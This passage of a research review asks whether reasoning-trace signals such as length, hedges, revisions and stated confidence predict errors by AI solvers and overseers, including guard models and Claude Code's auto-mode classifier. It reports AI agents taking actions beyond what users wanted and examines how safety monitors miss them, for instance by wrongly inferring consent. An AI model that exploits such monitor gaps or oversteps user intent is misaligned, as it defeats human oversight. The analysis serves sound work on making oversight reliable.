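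Their results show how much such a count depends on writing style. Every trace from the original Qwen3-8B model contained a listed phrase, with an average of 11.9 per 1,000 tokens. After the model was trained on concise traces from another model, only 13% of its traces contained one and the average fell to 0.27, while accuracy rose from 1% to 31%. Telling the trained model to consider alternatives raised the average to 0.66 with no clear change in accuracy. A threshold set for one model or prompt may therefore be useless for another.

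Another method is to have a language model read the trace and mark the revisions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has its annotator list each step where the trace abandons or corrects an idea, calculation or approach and adopts a new one, and give a reason for each. This can separate a real reversal from a stray "wait", but it requires another model run, and the result depends on what the annotator counts as a revision. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports mid-trace shifts in about 6% of traces, while Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, report self-correction in roughly 21 to 55% of reasoning models' responses. The models and tasks also differ, but a gap this large makes it unsafe to compare revision rates between studies.

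Researchers can also ignore the wording and record each change in the provisional answer. This method misses corrections that leave the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) used it on eight models and found that most of the reflection after a first candidate answer confirmed that answer. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they reached a candidate answer sooner. A count of reflections could therefore be highest on the easiest cases.

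### Word counts that mostly measure length

Devic and colleagues counted forking tokens, the words at which a model's text could most easily have gone another way. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 strongest gave an average AUROC of 0.738 over ten datasets, compared with 0.728 for trace length. Counting only the best single word for each dataset gave 0.724, and on seven of the ten datasets that word was "maybe". The 0.724 is a little high because the researchers picked the words after seeing which answers were wrong.

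These scores are similar because a trace twice as long has room for about twice as many uses of "maybe". In the two reasoning models that Devic and colleagues examined, the median rank correlation between length and the forking-token count was well above 0.8. Adding the two measures gave a score of 0.739, almost the same as the word count alone.

Althoubi tested whether hedges contain any information beyond length by estimating how many hedges a trace of a given length would normally contain and keeping only the surplus or shortfall. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this adjustment lowered the hedge count's AUROC from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the hedge count by the trace's length instead gave 0.611, but this may correct for length less completely. If hedges are denser in long traces, their density still partly reflects length.

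Doubt may still be related to error. If uncertainty leads a model to try more approaches, and each one adds text, length is partly a result of uncertainty, and controlling for length removes some of what the operator wants to measure. But the result suggests that an operator who already has the token count gains nothing by counting hedges, at least for this model on these problems.

Hedges did give information beyond length in Wang's comparison of models' attempts at visual puzzles. Wang adjusted for length, the model and the puzzle, and found about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters in failed attempts than in successful ones. On relational reasoning problems, the difference was too uncertain to interpret. The density of self-corrections didn't clearly differ between failed and successful attempts on either task.

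### Doubt followed by a check

A model that writes "maybe the sign is wrong" and then substitutes the answer back into the equation has dealt with its doubt. A hedge count treats this trace the same as one that leaves the question open. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore divide the number of hedges, h, by the number of phrases that mark checking, v, such as "let me check" or "substitute back":

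ratio = h/(v + 1)

Adding 1 to the number of checks prevents division by zero. A trace with six hedges scores 3 if it has one check and 1 if it has five. The ratio doesn't show whether a check addressed a particular doubt, or whether the check succeeded.

Models phrase doubt differently, so Pandey and colleagues built separate lists for each one. They started from words that several language models agreed on, then searched 90 reasoning traces from the target model for phrases with similar meanings. This step doesn't require knowing which answers were right. They tested the ratio on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Four of the models provided full traces, and the other three only summaries.

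| Signal | AUROC, full traces | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.798 | 0.778 |

The ratio did clearly better than length on full traces. It should depend less on length than a plain count does, because hedges and checks both accumulate as a trace grows. Computing the ratio's AUROC after Althoubi's adjustment would show how much of its advantage is independent of length. The advantage disappeared on summaries, so the ratio is of little use to customers whose providers hide the full traces.

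Traces with no hedges reached the right answer 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. They made up a quarter of the total and contained roughly 5% of the errors. Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 apparent errors among them and attributed 46 to faulty grading or ambiguous questions and eight to the model. But they rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the grader accepted, and the corrected accuracy of 99.4% may be too high.

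Traces without hedges are probably also short, so a fair test would compare them with the shortest quarter of traces, which an operator can find without a word list. The share without hedges also ranged from under 1% for summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rule whose accepted verdicts are 96% accurate would not improve on graders like those of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, which were already slightly more accurate than that.

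### Early repairs and late bursts

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied where revisions occur. Qwen3-8B attempted 60 AIME competition problems 100 times each. The same model, with reasoning switched off, then scored each line of each reasoning trace for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. The table counts lines with fairly high scores, and the ranges cover two possible cut-offs. A burst is a group of at least two such lines, each starting within 500 words of the one before.

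| | 2024 problems, right | 2024 problems, wrong | 2025 problems, right | 2025 problems, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one revision | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first revision | Word 2,500 | Word 3,500 | Word 2,100 | Word 3,500 |
| Lines in the last 5% of the trace that are revisions | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% | 1.0–1.2% | 5.0–5.3% |
| Bursts per trace | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.3–3.4 |

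Flagging every trace that contains a revision would catch nearly all the errors, but it would also flag about four in five right answers. The presence of a revision therefore has an AUROC of only about 0.6. The first revision usually comes earlier in traces that reach the right answer than in those that don't.

The number of bursts appears to separate right from wrong traces much better, but wrong traces are also far longer. On the 2024 problems, the median length was 14,898 words for wrong traces and 5,752 for right ones. Dividing the average number of bursts by these lengths gives roughly 0.27 bursts per 1,000 words in wrong traces and 0.21 in right ones, compared with 0.23 and 0.22 on the 2025 problems. The burst count therefore seems to measure mostly length.

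The timing of revisions is harder to explain by length. At the same relative point near the end, a line in a wrong trace was about five times as likely to be a revision as a line in a correct trace. A model that has found a sound answer normally finishes by confirming it and writing it up, so late revisions suggest that the model never settled on an answer. Some of this difference could come from traces that ran out of tokens mid-search, and some from differences between problems, because the figures pool all 60 problems and most of the wrong traces come from hard ones.

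Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared filters that discard doubtful traces. On the 2024 problems, 73% of all traces were right. A limit of 12,000 words discarded 30% of the traces and raised the reported accuracy to 80.6%, while a filter based on bursts discarded 47% and raised it to only 77.8%. The word limit also did better on the 2025 problems.

The paper reports that bursts do better than stricter word limits, but this may be due to its scoring. With a limit of 2,000 words, reported accuracy is 10.0% for one year and 6.7% for the other, which is exactly three and two problems out of 30. This suggests that a problem scored zero when none of its traces met the limit. A strict limit would then score lower for discarding every attempt at a hard problem, even though an operator might want to escalate those problems.

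Wrong traces were also longer and contained more bursts in 11 other combinations of model and dataset, although the difference was small on multiple-choice science questions. The models themselves produced the severity scores, and there were no human labels to check them against.

An operator with access to a model's token probabilities can track its uncertainty without relying on its words. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token, for instance by how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible next words. They summarised each trace by its average uncertainty near the start, middle and end, the slope of the best-fitting line through the uncertainty values, and how closely the values followed that line. They then trained a simple statistical model on answers marked right or wrong to learn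 which of these summaries went with errors.

For five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 on school word problems. In correct traces, uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly, as it might when a model finds the key step. On small logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 and was close to chance for two models. For one model, the AUROC on word problems had already reached 0.801 by the 300th token. Such an early warning could save computation, but many answers to school problems may be nearly finished by then. Unlike trace length, the method also needs a set of past verdicts that someone has checked.

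### When a revision is a repair

Nyandwi and colleagues provide the best evidence that revising and expressing doubt are different signals. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 models on six benchmarks, half of which included images. GPT-4o marked whether each response acknowledged doubt and whether it corrected an earlier step. They also ran a reasoning and a standard version of Qwen3-4B eight times on each of 250 mathematics problems to compare attempts at the same problem. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between responses with and without each behaviour.

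| | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks | Same problem, reasoning model | Same problem, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges doubt | −14 | −16 | +1 (not significant) | −9 |
| Corrects itself | +12 | +20 | +27 | +8 |

Responses that acknowledged doubt were less often right overall. But when the reasoning model attempted the same problem repeatedly, the attempts that acknowledged doubt were right just as often as the others. In that model, doubt seems to mark hard problems rather than bad attempts. Attempts in which the model corrected itself, by contrast, were more often right. This link was strongest when GPT-4o had found a fault in the reasoning. In those cases, accuracy was 39 points higher if the model had corrected itself.

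GPT-4o was given the right answer when it labelled the responses. This may have made it more likely to label a change as a correction when the change led to that answer, which would exaggerate the benefit. A manual check of 120 responses agreed with 95% of its labels, but repeating the labelling without providing the answer would be more convincing.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* found the reverse for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Traces that changed direction were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. But a shift was a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of only about 0.54, because only 7.6% of traces changed direction and most errors came without a shift. The comparison also pools different problems, and a model is likely to change direction more often on those it can't solve.

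Changing an answer can be a sign that the final answer is right, even when the model writes no reasoning. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly instead of generating text. They measured the probability of each answer after every pass, on 260 multiple-choice questions with the options in 25 different orders. In 32% of runs, one answer led for at least three passes and then lost to another. These runs were right 52% of the time, and their accuracy was 34% higher than in the other runs. If the 34% is a relative difference, the other runs were right about 39% of the time.

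In 72% of the changes, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, it first favoured "fish" as the classification of a starfish, then switched to "echinoderm". Initial answers based on resemblance were often wrong on these questions, so later passes had many mistakes to correct.

Much of the disagreement between studies may arise because the first answer is right more often in some than in others. Suppose an overseer reverses 40% of its wrong first verdicts and 2% of its right ones. If only two verdicts are possible, every reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases.

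| | First verdict right in 95% of cases | First verdict right in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes repaired | 20 | 240 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 19 | 8 |
| Reversed verdicts that end up right | 51% | 97% |
| Other verdicts that are right | 97% | 52% |

A reversal is a warning sign in the first column and a reassuring one in the second, even though the overseer is equally good at revising in both. Reversals in the first column slightly raise the number of right verdicts, from 950 to 951, but an operator should still escalate reversed verdicts because almost half of them are wrong. Most graders are closer to the first column. The same reasoning may help explain why Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction was associated with smaller gains in larger models. On mathematics problems with images, the gain was 30 points in a model with 2 billion parameters and 6 points in one with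 32 billion.

The reason for a revision also matters. Aneesh and colleagues told their smaller chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, and gave it no new information about the reactions. The model abandoned 22 to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. A revision is more likely to correct an answer when the model has found a specific error, such as a dropped minus sign.

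The model must then keep the improvement. *AhaPro* (2026) tests this on 400 picture-and-word puzzles with human-checked clues and solutions. It separates revisions that never reach a better interpretation from those that reach one and later lose it. Counting revisions does not distinguish either failure from a successful repair.

A revision is therefore most likely to correct a mistake when it comes early, has an identifiable reason and leads to an answer that the rest of the trace supports. Repeated reversals near the end are more likely to be a sign that the model hasn't resolved the case. An operator with the full trace could check whether the provisional verdict stayed the same over, say, the last quarter of it. This check would still have to outperform trace length as an uncertainty signal on an overseer's own verdicts.

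## Does the signal hold when the model is judging someone else's work?

No study appears to have directly tested whether the signal holds when a model judges someone else's work. The AUROCs for trace length, hedges and revisions all come from models answering questions, and no published study seems to have compared an overseer's trace length with its own wrong verdicts. Indirect evidence suggests the signal may be weaker for overseers. Some overseers seem to settle on a verdict before they write any reasoning, and long traces may mark cases where people disagree rather than cases the overseer gets wrong.

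A first test might not need new experiments. The 60 grading designs that Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared produced 36,000 verdicts on 600 answers, and the researchers stored the reasoning traces where they could get them. At 96.5% accuracy, about 1,260 of those verdicts are wrong, or about 21 per design. Many designs probably misjudge the same answers, but the data would still allow a rough estimate of how well trace length predicts an overseer's errors.

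### How judging differs from solving

A solver that makes no progress on an olympiad problem has nothing to submit, so it keeps going, which is one source of long wrong traces. An overseer usually only has to choose between two verdicts, and if it can't find a flaw in a proof, it can accept the proof at any point. A check that misses a flaw may therefore leave a short trace.

When there are only two possible verdicts, an overseer can also reach the right one for the wrong reason. It may reject a false proof because of a step that was sound. Its reasoning trace then contains a mistake, and perhaps signs of confusion, but the verdict counts as correct. Such cases weaken any link between trouble in the reasoning and wrong verdicts.

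An overseer may also see the reasoning behind the answer it is judging. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) examined models in this position. Both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning strongly influenced their verdicts, although they were asked to judge only the answer. Sound reasoning is some evidence of a right answer, but a model that doesn't know the answer may also be unable to tell whether the reasoning is sound, and may rely on its fluency instead. A fluent but false argument could then lead the model to approve a wrong answer quickly, leaving a short reasoning trace despite the error.

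Claude Code's auto mode avoids this influence by hiding the agent's argument from its classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. When Anthropic included them in a test, the classifier became worse at handling actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

The standard for a correct verdict may also be open to dispute. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims with evidence and asked for one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, four current models gave a one-sided verdict 21 to 48% of the time when the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and included three examples of its use. When the prompt only named the four labels, the rate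 was 59 to 64%. The evidence was the same, so the difference came from how fully the prompt explained the standard. Xu adds that nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels, so some one-sided verdicts may be defensible.

### Verdicts that come before the reasoning

If an overseer decides on a verdict before it starts writing, its trace justifies that verdict, and the trace's length may not reflect how hard the decision was. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found signs of this in guard models, which screen prompts and responses for harmful content.

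Na trained the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in two ways on 127,465 labelled examples. One version wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. They did almost equally well on public tests, with F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

Two further tests suggested that the reasoning guard's verdict was set early. Na regenerated the guard's reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, which changed the result on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of a reasoning trace, then applied it to earlier states. The classifier's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end.

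Neither test is conclusive. A model may need intermediate steps to add two long numbers, even if it gets the same correct total every time. And if 0.67 is an average over many inputs, it could stay the same while the figures for individual inputs rose and fell. The equal scores with and without reasoning are better evidence that the reasoning contributed little.

The result may also be specific to guards trained in this way. Their training examples contained reasoning written to support a known verdict, which could teach a model to justify a verdict rather than investigate. Their traces were also on the order of a hundred tokens long, which left little room for the repeated reversals that appear in wrong answers to competition mathematics.

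Even so, trace length could predict errors in such a guard, because a wrong verdict may take longer to justify. But the trace would not show the guard reversing its verdict or failing to reach one, which were the most promising signs in solvers. Running the guard again would not reveal most of its errors either. If it were wrong on 15% of inputs and a repeat changed 5% of verdicts, the repeat would miss at least two-thirds of the errors.

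Xu reports a related problem with token probabilities in gpt-oss-120b, an open model that had to write a short explanation before its verdict. The model put nearly all the probability on one verdict, whereas an operator might hope that a doubtful overseer would split it, say 60% on "refuted" and 40% on "conflicting". Over 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the model gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

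The model's explanation had already stated the conclusion before the verdict token, which only repeated it. This shows that the model had decided by the end of its explanation, but not whether it had decided before it began writing. Any doubt would have to appear earlier, in the text or in the probabilities of the words that first committed the model to one side.

Na found that a reasoning guard's probabilities were also close to 0 or 1, which made them poor at ranking cases. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, the guard caught 10.1% of harmful content, while a smaller classifier that wrote no reasoning caught 44.8%. The two models also differ in design, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

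An overseer's text can contain the evidence against its verdict without any sign of hesitation. Xu asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence for each claim pointed both ways. The answer was yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which GPT-5.6 Terra had given a one-sided verdict, and for 28 of 45 with Claude Sonnet 5. On claims where a one-sided verdict was right, the answer was yes only 7.5% of the time for Terra and 11.6% for Sonnet 5. As a signal, the answer would separate the two groups of claims with an AUROC of about 0.79 for Terra and 0.75 for Sonnet 5. However, this method requires a second run, and it failed Xu's validity checks for the other two models.

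In another condition, the models listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. Terra still gave one-sided verdicts on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. This mistake is a mismatch between the listed evidence and the verdict, so neither length nor a count of hedges would detect it.

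Bachar and colleagues came close to testing process signals on an overseer in their moderation study. They had the moderator models write out their reasoning and defined several measures of it, including average uncertainty per token and total uncertainty, which partly measures length because it grows with every token. But they left these measures out of their results because reasoning inflated the models' confidence.

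Despite that decision, the measures may still rank errors, because a moderator can be overconfident on every post and still write more on the posts it gets wrong. But unlike a solver, a moderator might not otherwise reason before answering. An operator who turns on reasoning just to measure trace length pays for the extra tokens and may make the moderator's other confidence measures less reliable.

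### What more reasoning does to verdicts

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It was mostly redundant for factual recall and short questions, where the better answer was often obvious. It sometimes made verdicts worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

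These patterns imply that a long trace means different things in different tasks. In a mathematics check, it may show that the proof had many steps to verify, while in a safety judgement it may show that the model has moved on to questions outside the policy. An operator who sets one token limit for both would be treating cases where extra reasoning tends to help the same as cases where it may do harm.

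*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in an earlier test of Qwen3 models. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, including when it used a rubric (a written list of criteria) instead of reasoning.

| Type of comparison | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
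| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points, but on safety the rubric helped much more than reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which depends on applying a specific policy. If a model errs mainly because it lacks the criteria, more reasoning won't supply them, and trace length may be a poor indicator of whether its verdict matches the policy.

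Raising the effort setting is a smaller change than switching reasoning on. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, going from low to medium effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong approvals. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. The kind of mistake an overseer makes therefore seems to depend much more on its instructions and the choice of model than on its effort setting.

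In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also found that higher effort did not change their main results. They compared three inexpensive language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges scored 5,003 text-criterion pairs, all with human labels. When a decision model called Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have coincided about half the time.

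Reasoning judges thus repeat many of the mistakes that a model makes without reasoning. Some of these may come from errors in the human labels, or from a shared tendency to score more harshly than people do. Either way, the cause lies in the item being judged or the standard applied to it, rather than in a particular attempt at reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch don't report whether the language models wrote more on these errors. If the models didn't, trace length would fail to flag the mistakes that different kinds of overseer share.

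*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of effort settings, and one part of the results got worse with more reasoning. The judges reviewed recordings of AI agents using a computer, some of them hundreds of steps long. For each step, the judge had to identify the agent's current subgoal and say whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. The table shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments agreed with human labels, where 100 is perfect agreement.

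| Effort | Output tokens per task | Feasible? | Progress? | Completed? | Average of all four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 |
| Low | 2,706 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| High | 4,900 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| Extra high | 7,072 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| Maximum | 12,004 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |

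Most of the overall gain came from judging completion. Agreement on feasibility fell because the model called fewer subgoals infeasible as it reasoned more. It called 9.7% infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, compared with 15.3% for humans. Wang and colleagues note that a subgoal can look infeasible until someone finds the right menu option, so this judgement is partly subjective. A model that reasons for longer may also have more opportunity to imagine a way to complete an infeasible subgoal.

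More reasoning can therefore shift verdicts towards approval instead of making them uniformly better. The table compares settings rather than individual traces, so it can't show whether the same shift happens among traces at a single setting. If it did, long traces would end in more wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections. An overall AUROC could hide this difference, so a test on overseers should report the two kinds of error separately.

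Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied longer reviews by varying how many of an agent's planned actions an overseer reviewed at once, not how long it reasoned. They made pairs of plans that were identical except for one wrong action. Reviewing two actions at a time, their main overseer rejected 79.5% of the bad plans and 19.4% of the good ones. Reviewing eight at a time, it rejected 97.0% of the bad plans and 93.5% of the good ones. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the overseer tells bad plans from good, fell from 0.602 to 0.035. All six overseers did best with one or two actions at a time.

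The main cause was missing information. In a batch of eight, the overseer reviews the last action before the first seven have run, so it can't see their results. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, the gap for batches of eight rose to 0.490. The overseers had rejected good plans for lack of evidence, although their instructions said that a missing result was not a sign of error. If missing information also makes an overseer reason for longer, trace length will rise for good and bad actions alike, and comparing trace lengths across reviews of different sizes would be misleading.

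### Auto mode's reasoning stage

Auto mode, an overseer that people use every day, shows what a reasoning stage does. According to Anthropic, safe operations, such as reading a file, and edits within the project skip the classifier. Everything else goes to the classifier's first stage, which answers with a single token and is told to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same input, is told to reason carefully, and makes the final decision.

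Anthropic tested the classifier on real commands from its employees, real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real commands | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real unwanted actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The increase in misses follows from the design. The second stage sees only what the first stage flagged, so it can clear a flag but can't add one. Any dangerous action that the first stage allowed has already run. If the first stage misses a share m of dangerous actions and the second stage wrongly clears a share c of those it receives, then

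total misses = m + (1 − m)c

The overall miss rate can never be lower than m, and it is higher unless the second stage makes no mistakes on dangerous actions. The figures imply that c is about 11% for the real unwanted actions and about 4% for the synthetic leaks. The second stage also clears about 95% of the false alarms, so it separates harmless from dangerous actions well. Misses rise because the second stage cannot correct the first stage's wrong approvals and adds some of its own.

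The figures therefore don't show that reasoning makes the classifier less accurate. The two stages also have different instructions, and a second stage that wrote no reasoning but was less inclined to block would probably produce a similar trade-off. The sample has only 52 real unwanted actions. Seventeen per cent of that is about nine actions, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

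The first stage writes no reasoning, so it has no trace length to measure. It accounts for about 39% of the misses on real unwanted actions and 32% of those on synthetic leaks. Even a perfect process signal in the second stage would not prevent these misses.

Trace length may not help much with the others. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the agent might respond with a forced update that overwrites the project's history, and the classifier might treat the request as permission for that update. As with Xu's fact-checkers, the relevant fact is in the reasoning, but the verdict is still wrong. A misreading of consent can take one sentence, so there is no obvious reason for these traces to be long.

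Auto mode escalates to a human based on how many actions it has blocked, not on how much effort those decisions took. It stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it doesn't catch an individual action that was wrongly approved.

Later improvements came from giving the classifier better information. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, Anthropic responded mainly by adding context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes. By August 2026, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a test where paid human reviewers caught 13.6%.

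### Long traces and human disagreement

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what makes a model reason longer about a judgement, using a task with no right answers. The researchers split 105 items from an existing test of everyday reasoning into 210 pairs of statements, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the second statement was given the first. Eight reasoning models rated each pair 30 times.

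Models wrote longer traces about pairs on which human ratings varied more. For Gemini 3, the rank correlation between average trace length and the spread of human ratings was 0.50, the highest of the eight models. Most of the others reached at least 0.30. Averaging 30 traces per pair removes much of the random variation in length, so an operator with a single trace should expect a weaker correlation.

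Trace length was less closely related to how long people took, with a correlation of at most 0.25 for any model. Length thus seems to reflect how contested a judgement is more than how much work it takes a person. This may be because models consider alternatives. In 90 of 100 sampled traces, the model considered other things that might have happened, and a pair that allows many outcomes gives it more to write about.

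The final ratings showed little of this uncertainty. Models rarely chose values near the middle of the scale, and their repeated ratings almost always varied less than people's. A long trace could therefore end in a firm answer to a question that divides people. In a follow-up with 30 of the pairs, raising the effort setting didn't significantly change any model's median rating.

Because there is no correct rating, these results can't show whether longer traces are more often wrong. But they suggest how trace length could appear to predict an overseer's errors when it only marks disputed cases. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 on whether a post is toxic for one post in five, agree on the rest, and that each post's label came from one randomly chosen person. A moderator that always gives the majority view on disputed posts will disagree with 40% of their labels. Suppose it is also wrong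 on 5% of the clear posts. If its traces are long on every disputed post and short on every other, trace length will have an AUROC of about 0.77 for predicting its apparent errors, even though two-thirds of those errors are verdicts most people would agree with.

Escalating disputed cases would still be somewhat useful for finding unclear rules, but it would not correct many mistakes, because a second reviewer would only add another opinion. To test whether trace length also predicts real errors, a researcher could collect several human labels for each case and calculate the AUROC only on cases where the labels agree. A result near 0.5 would mean that length was mostly identifying disputes.

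## Which signals do better, and which errors escape them all?

Agreement between repeated samples identifies wrong answers better than trace length does, but it requires running the model several times. Stated confidence takes almost no extra compute and can work nearly as well as agreement, especially if the model reasons before reporting it. Token probability often becomes less useful once a model reasons. Agreement, stated confidence and token probability are all bad at detecting errors that a model makes easily and repeats.

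### What the signals cost

| Signal | What it measures | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | How much the model wrote | None | Token count |
| Agreement | Share of repeated samples that give the same verdict | A full run for each extra sample | Verdicts |
| Token probability | How strongly the model favoured the words of its verdict | None | The model's probabilities |
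| Stated confidence | The confidence the model reports when asked | A few tokens or one short request | Text output |

Checking whether repeated samples agree takes a lot of computation when a model reasons at length. In the study by Althoubi, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,066 tokens per problem with reasoning on, so eight samples took about 56,500. Stopping once the answers agree can reduce the number of samples. In a simulation by Ding (2026) in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, this rule cut the average from 50 samples to about 20 without raising the error rate.

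The meaning of a model's stated confidence depends on when the operator asks for it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, while afterwards it can estimate whether its particular answer is right. Only the later estimate could help an operator choose between two attempts at the same case.

Different measures of confidence can also give different results for the same trace. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated QwQ-32B's confidence in its reasoning steps on a set of expert questions. Average confidence was 0.82 from the model's internal states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampling. Only 11% of the model's answers were right. The three scales aren't directly comparable, so an operator who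 changes method has to set a new threshold.

### Agreement and length on the same problems

Althoubi computed twelve signals for every answer. The table shows AUROCs for the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens as it wrote its answer.

| Signal and benchmarks | 8B, on | 8B, off | 32B, on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
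| Agreement, MATH-500 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Length, MATH-500 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, other four | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Length, other four | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Token entropy, average of all five | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Agreement did better than length in every comparison, by 0.05 to 0.17, but it required eight answers rather than one. Token entropy was close to chance on average, whereas the spread of the eight final answers had average AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88 across all eight models in the study.

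Length added little once agreement was known. Althoubi used MATH-500 to fit a formula that combined agreement with length, hedges and three other signals. On the other four benchmarks, the formula did no better than agreement alone.

Althoubi also tested whether these signals help choose between eight answers to the same problem, by giving more weight to answers that scored as more trustworthy on a signal. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly improved on a simple majority vote. Weighting changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of comparisons, and the new answer was right in 56.3% of those. Length and the other signals are of little use for choosing between answers once a majority exists.

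### Asking the model how sure it is

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) compares stated confidence with semantic entropy on 270 questions, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Semantic entropy is a version of agreement that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups.

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts | AUROC, mathematics |
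|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers without reasoning | 218 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

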